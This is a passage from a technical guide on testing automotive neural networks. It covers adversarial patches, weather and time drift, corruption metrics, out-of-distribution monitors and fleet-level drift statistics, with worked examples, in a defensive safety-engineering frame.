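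The size of the allowed change can also be meaningless. The digital attack in Alagarswamy and colleagues' audit had a budget of 0.3. If that refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, as is usual, every pixel could change by almost a third of its full range. A printed attack could not change a whole street scene that way. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that physical attacks are the larger threat and more important to test. Patches can raise a similar problem. In *RACF*, an attack that covered 90% or more of a stop sign always succeeded, but covering the same area with plain cardboard might have worked too. The test should include plain cardboard so that engineers can tell whether the pattern matters or only the covered area.

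An attack can also have a high success rate without affecting safety. In one driving sequence in *Off the Rails*, a random texture had an "attack success" of 100% on one of the four planning networks, but the collision rate did not change for any of the four.

Finally, results from one camera may not carry over to another. When Wu and colleagues tested the stronger version of their defence on their own stop sign, it reduced the average attack success rate to 2.5%. In an independent vehicle test with a wider-angle camera and newly optimised patterns, attacks on the same version had success rates of 22% and 31%. Both results are far better than those of the undefended detector, but a carmaker who used 2.5% in a safety analysis would have underestimated the success rate in the vehicle test by a factor of about ten.

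### What a test report must state

A carmaker can use a robustness figure only if the report gives enough detail for another engineer to repeat the test and see which safety goal the figure supports. The entries below are an illustrative example for a test of the patterned jacket.

| The report must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety goal and requirement | The car brakes in time for the wearer in at least 95% of approaches |
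| What the attacker wants, knows and can change | Wants to stay undetected; has a copy of the network; can print a pattern on the front and back of a jacket |
| Limits on the change, in physical units | Up to 40 by 50 cm, printable colours, wearer visible from the front or back |
| What counts as an error | No confirmed detection by the last point at which the car can still stop |
| Attacks used and how hard the testers searched | Three methods, one of them without gradients, all adapted to the defences in the car; the test uses the most effective pattern |
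| Checks on the attacks | Success rises with pattern size; a white-box attack does at least as well as a black-box one |
| Controls | Same wearer in a plain jacket and in a jacket with a random print |
| Test conditions | Production camera and software version; 20 and 50 km/h; daylight and dusk; dummy crossing from both sides |
| Results for single images | Accuracy with and without the pattern, by distance |
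| Results for the whole car | Missed braking, collisions, speed at impact, and hard stops without cause |
| Number of independent approaches and statistical confidence | No failures in 59 approaches, which supports 95% reliability against this pattern with 95% confidence |
| Certified results, if any | Type of change, radius in the units of the camera image, and whether the certified system is the one in the car |
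| What the test leaves out | Projected light, changes to the camera lens, patterns carried by several people |
| When the result expires | After retraining, a camera change or the publication of a stronger attack |

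## Measuring how performance holds up when conditions change

A detector that works despite adversarial patterns on jackets can still fail in its first northern winter. To prevent this, engineers have to find out which conditions the car will encounter and how often the network is wrong in each. Before release, they can test the network on artificially degraded images, on data from a city, season or sensor excluded from training, or on data collected later than its training data.

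### What each stress test can reveal

In a corruption test, software adds fog, noise, blur or another disturbance to labelled images, usually at several levels of severity. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the best-known set, "common corruptions", in 2019. KITTI-C, a benchmark built on German driving data, has 27 types of corruption for cameras and lidar at five severities, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). These tests simulate input shift, but only from disturbances that somebody thought of and could program. They can't reveal concept drift, because the labels never change, and they don't measure how often real cars meet such conditions.

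A held-out test uses real images. A manufacturer with footage from five cities can train five networks, leaving a different city out of each one's training data, and test each network on the omitted city. This reveals input shift between places, including differences in clothing or street furniture that engineers might not think to simulate. It can also reveal errors on road signs whose meanings differ across a border, if the labels follow local rules. The results measure how well the training method works for an unfamiliar city. The network that is sold has usually been trained on all five cities, so it needs a separate test set.

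In a time-split test, the team might train on footage up to the end of 2024 and test on footage from 2025 and 2026. Abrecht and colleagues list seasons, ageing sensors, fashion and new technology among the causes of shift over time. Concept drift shows up only in later data, and only if annotators label that data by the rules in force at the time. If they keep labelling electric scooter riders as vehicles after the manufacturer changes the definition, the outdated network will appear to be right. Even with correct labels, the test covers only changes that have already happened.

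Much of the evidence on time splits comes from fields other than driving. In *Drift Happens* (2026), which used 37,921 American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, accuracy fell as the gap between training and test dates grew. The decline isn't always steady. *Wild-Time* (2022) used the same collection, and its networks did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. These results illustrate the method, but a carmaker can't use them to estimate how quickly a pedestrian detector goes out of date.

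Accuracy may also fall because later data is harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on portraits from familiar years and 77% on later ones. The network still reached about 90% of the performance of an oracle, the reference for what was achievable on the later portraits, so most of the gap came from harder images. A carmaker can check for this by training a second network on part of the later footage and testing both on the rest. If the old network misses 15% of pedestrians and the new one misses 14%, retraining will not help much.

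The team can separate a change in the mix of pedestrians from a change in how the network handles each kind. Let q be the share of pedestrians in a group and m the miss rate in that group, with q′ and m′ for the later period. Summing over all groups,

change in overall miss rate = Σ (q′ − q) · m + Σ q′ · (m′ − m)

With the earlier figures for hooded coats, the first sum is 0.3 × 30% − 0.3 × 5%, or 7.5 percentage points, which accounts for the whole rise from 7.5% to 15%. If the later test shows 18% instead, the other 3 points belong to the second sum. They could come from concept drift, dirty lenses or a new style of coat, so someone has to look at the images and their labels to find the cause.

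### An average that hides a failure

The simplest metric is the *relative performance drop*. If A is a score for which higher is better,

drop = (A_clear − A_condition) / A_clear

*Mean corruption error* (mCE) compares a network with a fixed reference network. Let E(c, s) be the network's error under corruption c at severity s, and E_ref(c, s) the reference network's error. For each corruption, the engineer calculates

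CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ E_ref(c, s)

where both sums run over the severities, and then averages CE(c) over all corruptions. The division stops a corruption that is hard for every network from dominating the average. It also makes mCE a measure for ranking networks. A value of 0.8 means 20% less error than the reference, which is little comfort if the reference was poor.

The *worst-group miss rate* fits a safety goal better. It is the highest value, over all groups g, of

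missed pedestrians in g / all pedestrians in g

Suppose the team tests the pedestrian detector in four conditions, in proportion to how often emergencies occur in each on the road. The last column uses the rule of 6 detections in 12 images and assumes that misses are independent. The budget is 200 failures per million emergencies.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate | Failures to confirm per million emergencies |
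|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 6,000 | 300 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Rain | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | 12 |
| Night | 1,500 | 150 | 10% | 50 |
| Falling snow | 500 | 150 | 30% | 38,600 |
| All | 10,000 | 760 | 7.6% | about 1,900 |

Because the failure probability rises steeply with the miss rate, the engineer has to apply the binomial formula to each condition before averaging. The average failure probability is almost ten times the budget, and nearly all of it comes from snow. The overall miss rate is 7.6%, well under the requirement of 10%, but putting it straight into the formula gives only 8 failures per million, which understates the risk.

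The relative drop also understates the problem. The detection rate falls from 95% on a clear day to 70% in snow, a relative drop of 26%, but the number of missed pedestrians rises sixfold, from 5 to 30 per hundred.

Dividing the data into ever smaller groups makes it more likely that some will show misleading results by chance. If a detector's true miss rate is 8% in every group and the team tests 100 groups of 50 pedestrians, there is about a four in five chance that at least one group will show a miss rate of 18% or more. Each group therefore needs enough independent samples to support its own result, and the team should define the groups before the test.

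### Detectors in bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset, then tested them without adaptation on real fog, rain, snow and night images from the ACDC dataset. Mean average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms over all confidence thresholds, fell by up to 62.90% at night. The weakest detector, DETR, kept 69% of its clear-weather score on average over the four conditions. The change of conditions worsened detection of buses most and cars least.

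Mahin and colleagues say their design isolates the effect of the environment, but the clear-weather baseline comes from BDD100K and the bad-weather results from ACDC. The drop in performance may therefore include differences in cameras, streets and labelling. A clear-day test with ACDC's camera and roads would have separated these differences from the effect of the environment. Some of the groups are also very small, with 23 buses in fog and 22 trucks at night.

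Average precision doesn't show how many objects a detector misses at the threshold it uses in the car. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this directly. They left a detector's weights unchanged and looked for a confidence threshold that would keep the share of missed objects within a budget α of 20%. Their method, conformal risk control, takes the highest threshold τ that satisfies

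(n · R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed per image in n calibration images. With 100 images, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of the objects in them. The bound then holds on average for new images from the same conditions.

A calibrated threshold can fail when conditions change. On DAWN, a collection of real bad-weather images, one threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% at night. Using a separate threshold for each condition brought every miss rate back within the budget, but at night the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Those alarms cover many kinds of object, and most would lie outside the car's path, but an emergency braking system could hardly use such output. A drift test for the pedestrian detector should therefore report both misses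 and false alarms. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not pick out fog.

### Snow, lidar and maps seen from above

Similar losses appear in 3D perception. *RESBev* (2026) covers networks that turn camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above. Their score, intersection over union (IoU), is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover together. The test added artificial snow at three severities:

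| Network | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Drop at severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBEV | 55.70 | 22.85 | 16.76 | 12.59 | 77% |
| BEVFormer | 46.70 | 32.85 | 27.09 | 24.39 | 48% |
| GaussianLSS | 42.80 | 21.23 | 16.56 | 10.45 | 76% |
| LSS | 33.03 | 17.69 | 8.34 | 4.76 | 86% |

SimpleBEV is the best of the four networks on clean images, but it falls well behind BEVFormer in even the mildest snow. A carmaker that chose by the clean score would therefore pick the wrong network for snow. With LSS as the reference and 100 minus IoU as the error, the corruption error for snow is 0.80 for BEVFormer, 0.92 for SimpleBEV and 0.94 for GaussianLSS. *RESBev* also proposes an add-on, which kept BEVFormer's IoU at 38.85 in the heaviest snow.

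Networks that combine several sensors still perform worse when conditions change. *MSC-Bench* (2025) applied 16 combinations of camera and lidar corruption to six 3D detectors and four mapping networks, and found substantial performance losses in bad weather and after sensor failures. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that every network lost more accuracy when the lidar data were corrupted than when the camera images were. It also tested both kinds of corruption together, using heavy fog, snow and motion blur. Safety engineers need such joint tests because heavy snow can degrade both sensors at once.

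Artificial disturbances contain random elements, so a network may score well on a single run by chance. For its weather tests, *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) evaluated each fixed network on three independently generated versions of every disturbance. Results from different papers are harder to compare because benchmarks differ in their corruption methods, severity levels and evaluation software, so *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats published scores only as context. A carmaker comparing two suppliers should therefore run both networks on the same test.

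### Ten million steering predictions

Performance can also be plotted against the measured distance between the test data and the training data. For all test images at about distance d,

miss rate at d = missed pedestrians at d / all pedestrians at d

If the curve rises steadily, the team can look for the greatest distance at which the detector still meets its requirement.

In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) tested how well networks steer when their input images change. They recorded 21,455 images on two simulated roads in a game engine, each with the correct steering angle. They made 241 versions of each image by adding the same number, from −120 to +120, to every pixel value (on a scale of 0 to 255). Altogether the networks made 10,360,826 predictions. At a shift of +80 the steering was at the limit of following the road, and at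 +120 it had clearly failed. Sikar and Garcez placed the limit of safety between 40 and 80 and set their threshold at 40 in both directions.

They measured distance by comparing histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness value. If P(v) and Q(v) are the shares of pixels with value v in a training image and a new image,

histogram intersection = Σ min(P(v), Q(v))

The histogram intersection is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no overlap. They also tested two other distances but preferred this one because it needs the least computation. The car would accept the network's output when the intersection was above 0.40 and otherwise hand control to a person.

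The paper's own figures show that this rule is rough. For 20 pairs of random images, the intersection is between 0.61 and 0.92 without any shift. At shifts of 80 in either direction, it is always below 0.40, so the rule rejects every comparison, as intended. But it is also below 0.40 in 14 of the 40 comparisons at shifts of 40, which Sikar and Garcez consider safe. So the car would often hand over control when the network was still steering well.

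The predictions also all come from the same 21,455 images, so the evidence is narrower than their number suggests. The images were recordings, so the test was not closed-loop either. Sikar and Garcez call their study a toy example, and its main value is in linking a measured distance to a measured error. A brightness histogram would be a poor distance measure for the pedestrian detector, because a hooded coat changes only a small part of the image and the histogram ignores where the pixels are.

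### A battery estimator, and ageing as drift

Drift affects estimates of battery charge as well as cameras. An electric car has to estimate its battery's state of charge (the remaining charge as a percentage of capacity), which can't be measured directly. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and in extreme cases go into thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature.

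In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tested a network that makes this estimate from the last 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature. They scaled each reading to between 0 and 1 and stored it as a 64-bit number. They then forced one bit to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge and compared the network's estimates with those from the undisturbed data. They tested 62 bits in each of the three inputs with both kinds of fault, for a total of 372 cases.

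Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature. The size of the disturbance didn't predict its effect, since bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most but changed the estimates least. The effect also depended on the battery's charge. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, large errors appeared only below about 44% charge. Above that level the bit was already 1, so the fault changed nothing. Below it, the scaled voltage fell under 0.5, and forcing the bit to 1 turned a reading of 0.4, for example, into 1.6. A test at a single charge level could have missed the fault.

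Skoglund and colleagues compared the network's estimates with its earlier output, not with the true charge, so the experiment measures sensitivity. It also does not test drift, because a stuck bit is a hardware fault. They propose a simpler monitor that blocks dangerous estimates, but leave its evaluation to future work.

They name ageing as one of the difficulties of estimating charge, and it is a good example of drift. Suppose a cell holds 3.0 ampere-hours when new and 2.4 after some years. Drawing 1.2 ampere-hours from a full cell leaves 60% of its charge when new but only 50% when old. Its internal resistance also rises, which lowers its voltage under load. If resistance rises from 0.03 to 0.05 ohms, a current of 3 amperes lowers the voltage by an extra 0.06 volts. This drop could make a network trained on new cells underestimate the charge, which is the dangerous kind of error.

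For this network, ageing is concept drift in the strict sense, because the same voltage, current and temperature readings have a different correct answer once the cell has aged. If the network also received a reliable measure of the cell's age or health, the correct answer for any complete set of inputs could stay the same, and old cells would be an input shift. An engineer therefore has to know the network's inputs before deciding which kind of drift to test for. Either test needs data from cells at several ages, with the true charge measured in a laboratory. The network in this study was trained on only six mixed discharge cycles.

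### How the tests mislead

Artificial weather may be unlike real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested many networks that label each pixel of a street scene, using both 15 synthetic corruptions and real images from ACDC. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across networks, where a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement:

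| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall and that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for a safety analysis, because a high correlation between results in artificial and real snow shows which networks tend to do better than others in real snow, but not how many pedestrians each network will miss there.

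Severity levels are equally hard to interpret. In *SenseWeather* (2026), a benchmark for robots, raising the weather intensity almost always degraded the camera image but did not reliably predict how hard the perception task became. A result such as "the detector passed at severity 3" therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of difficulty on the road.

Researchers also tend to test the conditions for which data exist. Mahin and colleagues tested fog, rain, snow and night because those are the four conditions in ACDC. Low sun, which caused the missed pedestrian in the running example, is not among them. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for software that estimates quantities from other sensors' readings, covers ten kinds of sensor failure but disturbs only one sensor at a time. It sets every disturbance at a strength of three standard deviations by convention. The paper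 acknowledges both limits.

Choosing a pass mark after seeing the results is the easiest mistake to overlook. Sikar and Garcez set their limit of 40 using the same curves it is meant to evaluate. Mahin and colleagues call a detector "highly robust" if it keeps at least 90% of its clear-weather score, but they don't base that figure on a safety goal. A detector that misses 20% of pedestrians in clear weather and 22% in rain keeps 97.5% of its detection rate but is still unsafe.

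Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, show a better order of work. Their network estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. They require that for every disturbance m in a stated range,

Pr(change in the estimate ≤ α) ≥ p

To find the tolerance α, they simulated how position errors affect the motor's speed, with limits of 2% on the deviation and 10 milliseconds on its duration. They chose a cautious α of 3 degrees and set p to 0.95. The ranges for gain, bias and noise came from typical current-sensor specifications. The network met the requirement for gain and noise, but a constant bias in the readings could make it fail. The method involves some judgment, since they assumed the value of p and some of the other ranges, but the limits come from the motor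 and its sensors, not from the network's performance.

### From the operational design domain to the test data

The same reasoning applies to the pedestrian detector's test conditions. Scholz and colleagues refine the operational design domain step by step, from limits on the whole system down to the noise that one network must tolerate. For the detector, the team has to restate "works in fog" as a visibility in metres. The restoration study mentioned above used 442 real fog samples from a dataset with visibilities between 20 and 100 metres. Under the earlier assumptions, a car at 50 km/h must see the pedestrian from about 23 metres away, so no camera network can meet the requirement when visibility is 20 metres. The team has to exclude such fog from the domain or limit the speed in it.

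The team can then divide the domain into combinations of conditions and count how many have enough test data. Five kinds of weather, three kinds of light and four regions make 60 combinations. If 54 have enough data, coverage is 90%. If the other six account for only 4% of driving, coverage weighted by exposure is 96%. Both percentages can be this high even if the missing six are all snow at dusk or at night, where the detector is most likely to fail. The team should therefore list the missing combinations alongside any coverage percentage, and either collect the data or take those conditions out of the domain.

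*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains how to turn the domain into data requirements under ISO/PAS 8800. The standard's dataset properties include completeness, representativeness, independence and temporality. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the car is meant to drive at night. Independence fails if neighbouring frames of one video are in both the training and test sets. The paper cites work on two mapping datasets that revisit the same streets in training and testing. When researchers separated the locations, the measured performance fell significantly.

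Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues checked the documentation of several public datasets. For nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, they found no evidence of independence and only partial evidence of representativeness and temporality. For KITTI, they found no evidence of temporality. A carmaker can still use these datasets to train or compare networks, but they are weak evidence about drift.

Real bad-weather data are also hard to replace. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), adding some real snow scans to clear-weather lidar data greatly improved detection in snow for every object class, although training on real snow scans alone worked even better.

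One of the example requirements in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* is that the real-world test set "shall include at least '2200' number of frames". A supplier could meet this with 2,200 frames from one sunny afternoon. Another caps the occlusion of annotated pedestrians at 70%, which would leave out the most deeply hidden people, such as someone just emerging from behind a van. For falling snow in the northern market, a more useful requirement would read as follows:

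- The test set contains enough independent pedestrians within the critical distance to verify a miss rate of 10% in falling snow, separately for day, dusk and night.
- The production camera recorded them, on streets that do not appear in the training data.
- All images date from the two most recent winters, and annotators labelled them by the current definition of a pedestrian.
- The team fixed the groups and the pass mark before running the network on the images.
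- The result expires after the following winter, or earlier if the camera, the market or the definition changes.

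## Detecting strange inputs and drift in vehicles on the road

Even a careful test set contains only images from past winters, so engineers have to keep checking the pedestrian detector after customers start driving the car. A monitor inside the car checks each image, or the network's output for it, within milliseconds, while the car can still react. A separate test uses data from the whole fleet to detect whether the mix of images has changed over days or months, so the manufacturer can investigate and perhaps retrain the network. One person in an odd costume can trigger the monitor without affecting the fleet's statistics. The fleet test is still needed because a northern winter may change the mix a great deal without any single image being strange enough to trigger the monitor.

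### Monitors inside the car

An *out-of-distribution score* measures how far an input lies from the training data. A common one uses the list of numbers z that the network computes internally for each image. If μ is the average of these lists over the training images, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

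The monitor raises an alarm when d passes a threshold. Another method trains a second network to compress and rebuild the training images, and flags as strange any image it rebuilds badly.

An *uncertainty estimate* measures how far the network's answer can be trusted. The network's confidence score is a poor estimate, because networks often give wrong answers high scores. Engineers can instead run the network several times with some of its connections switched off at random, or run several different networks, and measure how much the answers disagree. At 20 images a second, ten runs per image means 200 runs a second. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, conclude from a survey of the field that such estimates are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

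A *plausibility check* tests the output against rules about how objects behave. People do not vanish and reappear from one image to the next, so a flickering box around a person suggests an error. These checks need little computation, but someone has to write the rules.

The fourth kind of monitor *compares the network with another sensor*. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that checks a camera network against lidar points and another that uses a second camera to find missed objects. Burton's radar check for missed pedestrians is another example. A backup sensor may also help when a detector trained in summer has to detect people in winter clothing, because a radar can register that something is standing in the road without recognising the clothing. Ferreira and colleagues write that a backup sensor can't help in this case, which looks too strong.

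A monitor for emergency braking has to find people the detector missed. Many out-of-distribution methods score the boxes that the detector draws, so a missed pedestrian gets no score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detectors, criticises the usual metrics for not measuring how often a detector ignores an unknown object. Some newer monitors predict misses directly. The one in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) is trained on examples labelled by whether the detector missed a person. *TRIM* (2026) uses a lidar detector's internal activations over several frames, and on the nuScenes driving dataset it distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical single-frame monitor.

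### The figures a safety engineer needs

Suppose a team counts every dangerous error in a test, meaning one that would stop the car from braking in time or make it brake hard without cause. It can then calculate

share caught = dangerous errors with an alarm in time / all dangerous errors

false alarms per hour = alarms without a dangerous error / hours of driving

detection delay = time of the first alarm − time at which the problem began

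The share of strange inputs and drift that a monitor catches is its diagnostic coverage. Detection delay needs careful averaging, because a run in which the monitor never raises an alarm has no delay. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of learned controllers, keeps such runs in the results by treating them as censored at the end of the run.

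The acceptable delay depends on the time available. At 50 km/h, the pedestrian detector first sees a pedestrian 23 metres away, and the car must start braking by 15 metres, which leaves 0.6 seconds. If the monitor only warns a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 35 metres before braking, so the warning has to come about 50 metres before the pedestrian. In this emergency, the monitor therefore helps only if the car brakes by itself. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but uses up some of the 0.6 seconds. In a worked example, Werling and colleagues at BMW attribute most of the braking delay to repeated confirmation in each sensor channel, but keep it because the car would otherwise brake falsely too often.

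Researchers usually report the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen strange input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but the car uses only one. It also doesn't account for how rare dangerous inputs are or how long an alarm takes.

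Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.95, and the scores of normal and dangerous images follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 95% of dangerous images also flags 25% of normal ones. At 72,000 images an hour, that is about 18,000 false alarms an hour. If the engineer raises the threshold to allow only one false alarm an hour, the monitor catches 3% of dangerous images.

Measured results from two studies outside driving show that a detector can rank inputs well and still give useless alarms. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) covers detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. At the threshold that caught 90% of unusual frames, the median was about 31,900 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned controllers, the detector with the highest AUROC took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, because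 its threshold was set at the highest score seen in normal validation data.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods across the whole development of an autonomous system. They ask for measurable requirements, such as a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, instead of "a robust OOD detector". For safety-critical systems, they consider avoiding missed detections more important than achieving a high AUROC, although too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. They also found that very few papers report how long the monitor takes to run, and even fewer report the worst-case time, which an engineer with a limit of 50 milliseconds per image needs to know.

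Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out of distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". Their example is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes its network very uncertain, although the colour is irrelevant to the task. Conversely, a network can be wrong about an image that closely resembles its training data. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge monitors by whether they catch the network's wrong outputs. They report that most out-of-distribution detectors in an earlier benchmark had many false positives and false negatives when judged this way.

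Detecting an error matters only if the detection changes what the car does. Ferreira and colleagues describe three measures of a monitor's effect, called safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. Engineers can estimate them by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. If the car fails to brake in 20 of 1,000 simulated approaches without the monitor and in 8 with it, the monitor has prevented 12 failures (the safety gain) and 8 remain (the residual hazard). Availability loss covers the occasions when the monitor intervened although the car would have coped without it.

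### FAME, a monitor built from a safety rule

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a plausibility monitor on a pedestrian detector. Their framework, FAME, starts with a safety rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured values may change over time. One of their examples is

G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some time within the next 0.1 seconds". The rule therefore requires that whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, its confidence score exceeds 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Engineers derive rules from the safety goals, try to break them with simulated sensor faults and bad weather, and adjust the thresholds. A program then turns each rule into monitoring code, which keeps recent values in a small buffer and reports any violation and its size.

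The experiment ran the YOLOv4 detector in the driving simulator CARLA. The rule required a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time and under 1 megabyte of memory.

| Scenarios | Runs | Runs in which the detector broke the rule | Result of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear visibility, ordinary traffic | 100 | 1 (reported as 99% reliability) | No false alarms |
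| Rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians | 100 | 31 | 29 detected (93.5%) |

In one of the detected failures, the simulated car turned into low sun, glare saturated the camera, and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had a record of her from before the turn, so it raised an alarm when she disappeared from the network's output. In both undetected failures, the network classified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue.

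The 93.5% detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. A high rate is therefore almost guaranteed. A more useful figure would be the share of all dangerously missed pedestrians that the monitor catches. The rule applies only to objects that the network has already classified as pedestrians, so the monitor can't catch someone the network never detects, such as a person whose patterned jacket prevents detection from the start. The new rule that Yang and Wang propose to fix the statue error also has a problem, because it compares the network's output with the object's true class, which is available in a simulator but not on the road.

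The samples are also small. With 29 of 31 failures detected, the true detection rate could be from 79% to 99% at 95% confidence. Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6% per run for false alarms. If a run lasted one minute, that limit would allow about two false alarms an hour.

Yang and Wang also suggest that a monitor developed to ASIL B could help a network serve an ASIL D function. But each element would have to meet the original requirement alone, and a monitor can't do that if it gets its list of pedestrians from the network. FAME still looks worthwhile as a lightweight check for flickering and vanishing detections, used alongside a sensor that can find people independently.

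### Attackers who know the monitor

Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend monitors designed to detect such inputs. One type slightly compresses the image or slightly changes the network, then runs the detection again. A carefully tuned adversarial pattern may stop working after such a change, whereas an ordinary pedestrian should remain detectable. This again requires several runs per image.

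Engineers usually evaluate these monitors by applying a known attack to half of a test set and counting how many altered images the monitor flags. The result says little about an attacker who has the monitor's software. If s(x′) is the detector's confidence that the altered image contains a pedestrian, and d(x′) is the monitor's score, that attacker can search for the image that minimises

s(x′) + w · d(x′)

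where the weight w sets how much effort goes into avoiding the alarm. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used attacks tailored in this way to defeat all ten detection methods that they examined.

Even without such a search, an attacker can keep trying new patterns until one gets through. If a monitor catches 95% of newly generated patterns, and the patterns succeed independently, an attacker who tests 60 of them at home has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the monitor misses, and can then use only that one on the road. Ferreira and colleagues list gradient hiding among the available defences, but it only stops attacks that rely on gradients.

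Comparison with radar is more promising, because the attacker would need a second physical trick to change the radar echo. A safety team should still tell the testers exactly how the comparison works, including how the car resolves a disagreement between the sensors.

### Testing whether the stream has changed

A fleet-level test can use many images and does not have to give a result immediately. A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the old and new data came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one variable at a time. The team might choose the confidence score of each confirmed pedestrian, because the car already computes it.

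1. Collect a reference sample of n scores from the conditions in which the team validated the network.
2. Collect a new sample of m scores from one week of driving.
3. For every value v, calculate the share of scores at or below v in each sample, F_ref(v) and F_new(v).
4. Find the largest gap, D = max |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|.
5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds √(−½ ln(α/2)) · √((n + m)/(n · m)), where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm.

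With n = m = 1,000 and α = 1%, the threshold is 0.073. Suppose one week's scores look like this:

| Score at or below | Reference | New week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5% | 8% | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 12% | 19% | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 36% | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 55% | 63% | 0.08 |

If 0.11 is the largest gap at any value of v, D is 0.11 and the test raises an alarm. Pedestrians now get lower scores than they did during validation.

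At α = 1%, a weekly test gives a false alarm about once every two years. If the team tests 20 different numbers every week, it should expect about ten false alarms a year. Dividing α by 20 brings the rate back to about one every two years and raises the threshold to 0.091, which the example still exceeds.

The window size also determines which changes the test can detect. With only 100 new scores, the threshold is 0.17 and the test misses the change. With a million scores in each sample, the threshold is 0.0023 and the test flags differences too small to concern a safety engineer. The formula requires independent samples. If the 1,000 new scores come from 50 drives with 20 nearly identical scores each, the effective sample size is closer to 50 than 1,000, and the threshold should be about 0.24.

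A *divergence* measures the size of the difference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution P from the reference distribution Q is

KL = Σ P(b) · ln(P(b)/Q(b))

where the sum runs over ranges b of the score. The table gives five ranges, from "up to 0.6" to "above 0.9", with shares of 5, 7, 13, 30 and 45% in the reference and 8, 11, 17, 27 and 37% in the new week. The divergence is 0.032. With samples of this size, chance alone would push it above about 0.013 in one week in a hundred. The team can track the figure over time, but it becomes infinite if a range has no scores in the reference and some in the new week, so the ranges must not be too narrow.

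A *sequential detector* updates its result with every new value. In the Page–Hinkley test, the engineer takes a value xᵢ each day, subtracts its normal mean μ and a tolerance δ, and adds up the results:

U_t = Σ (xᵢ − μ − δ), for i from 1 to t

The test raises an alarm when U_t exceeds its lowest value so far by more than λ. Small daily excesses add up, and earlier quiet months don't offset them.

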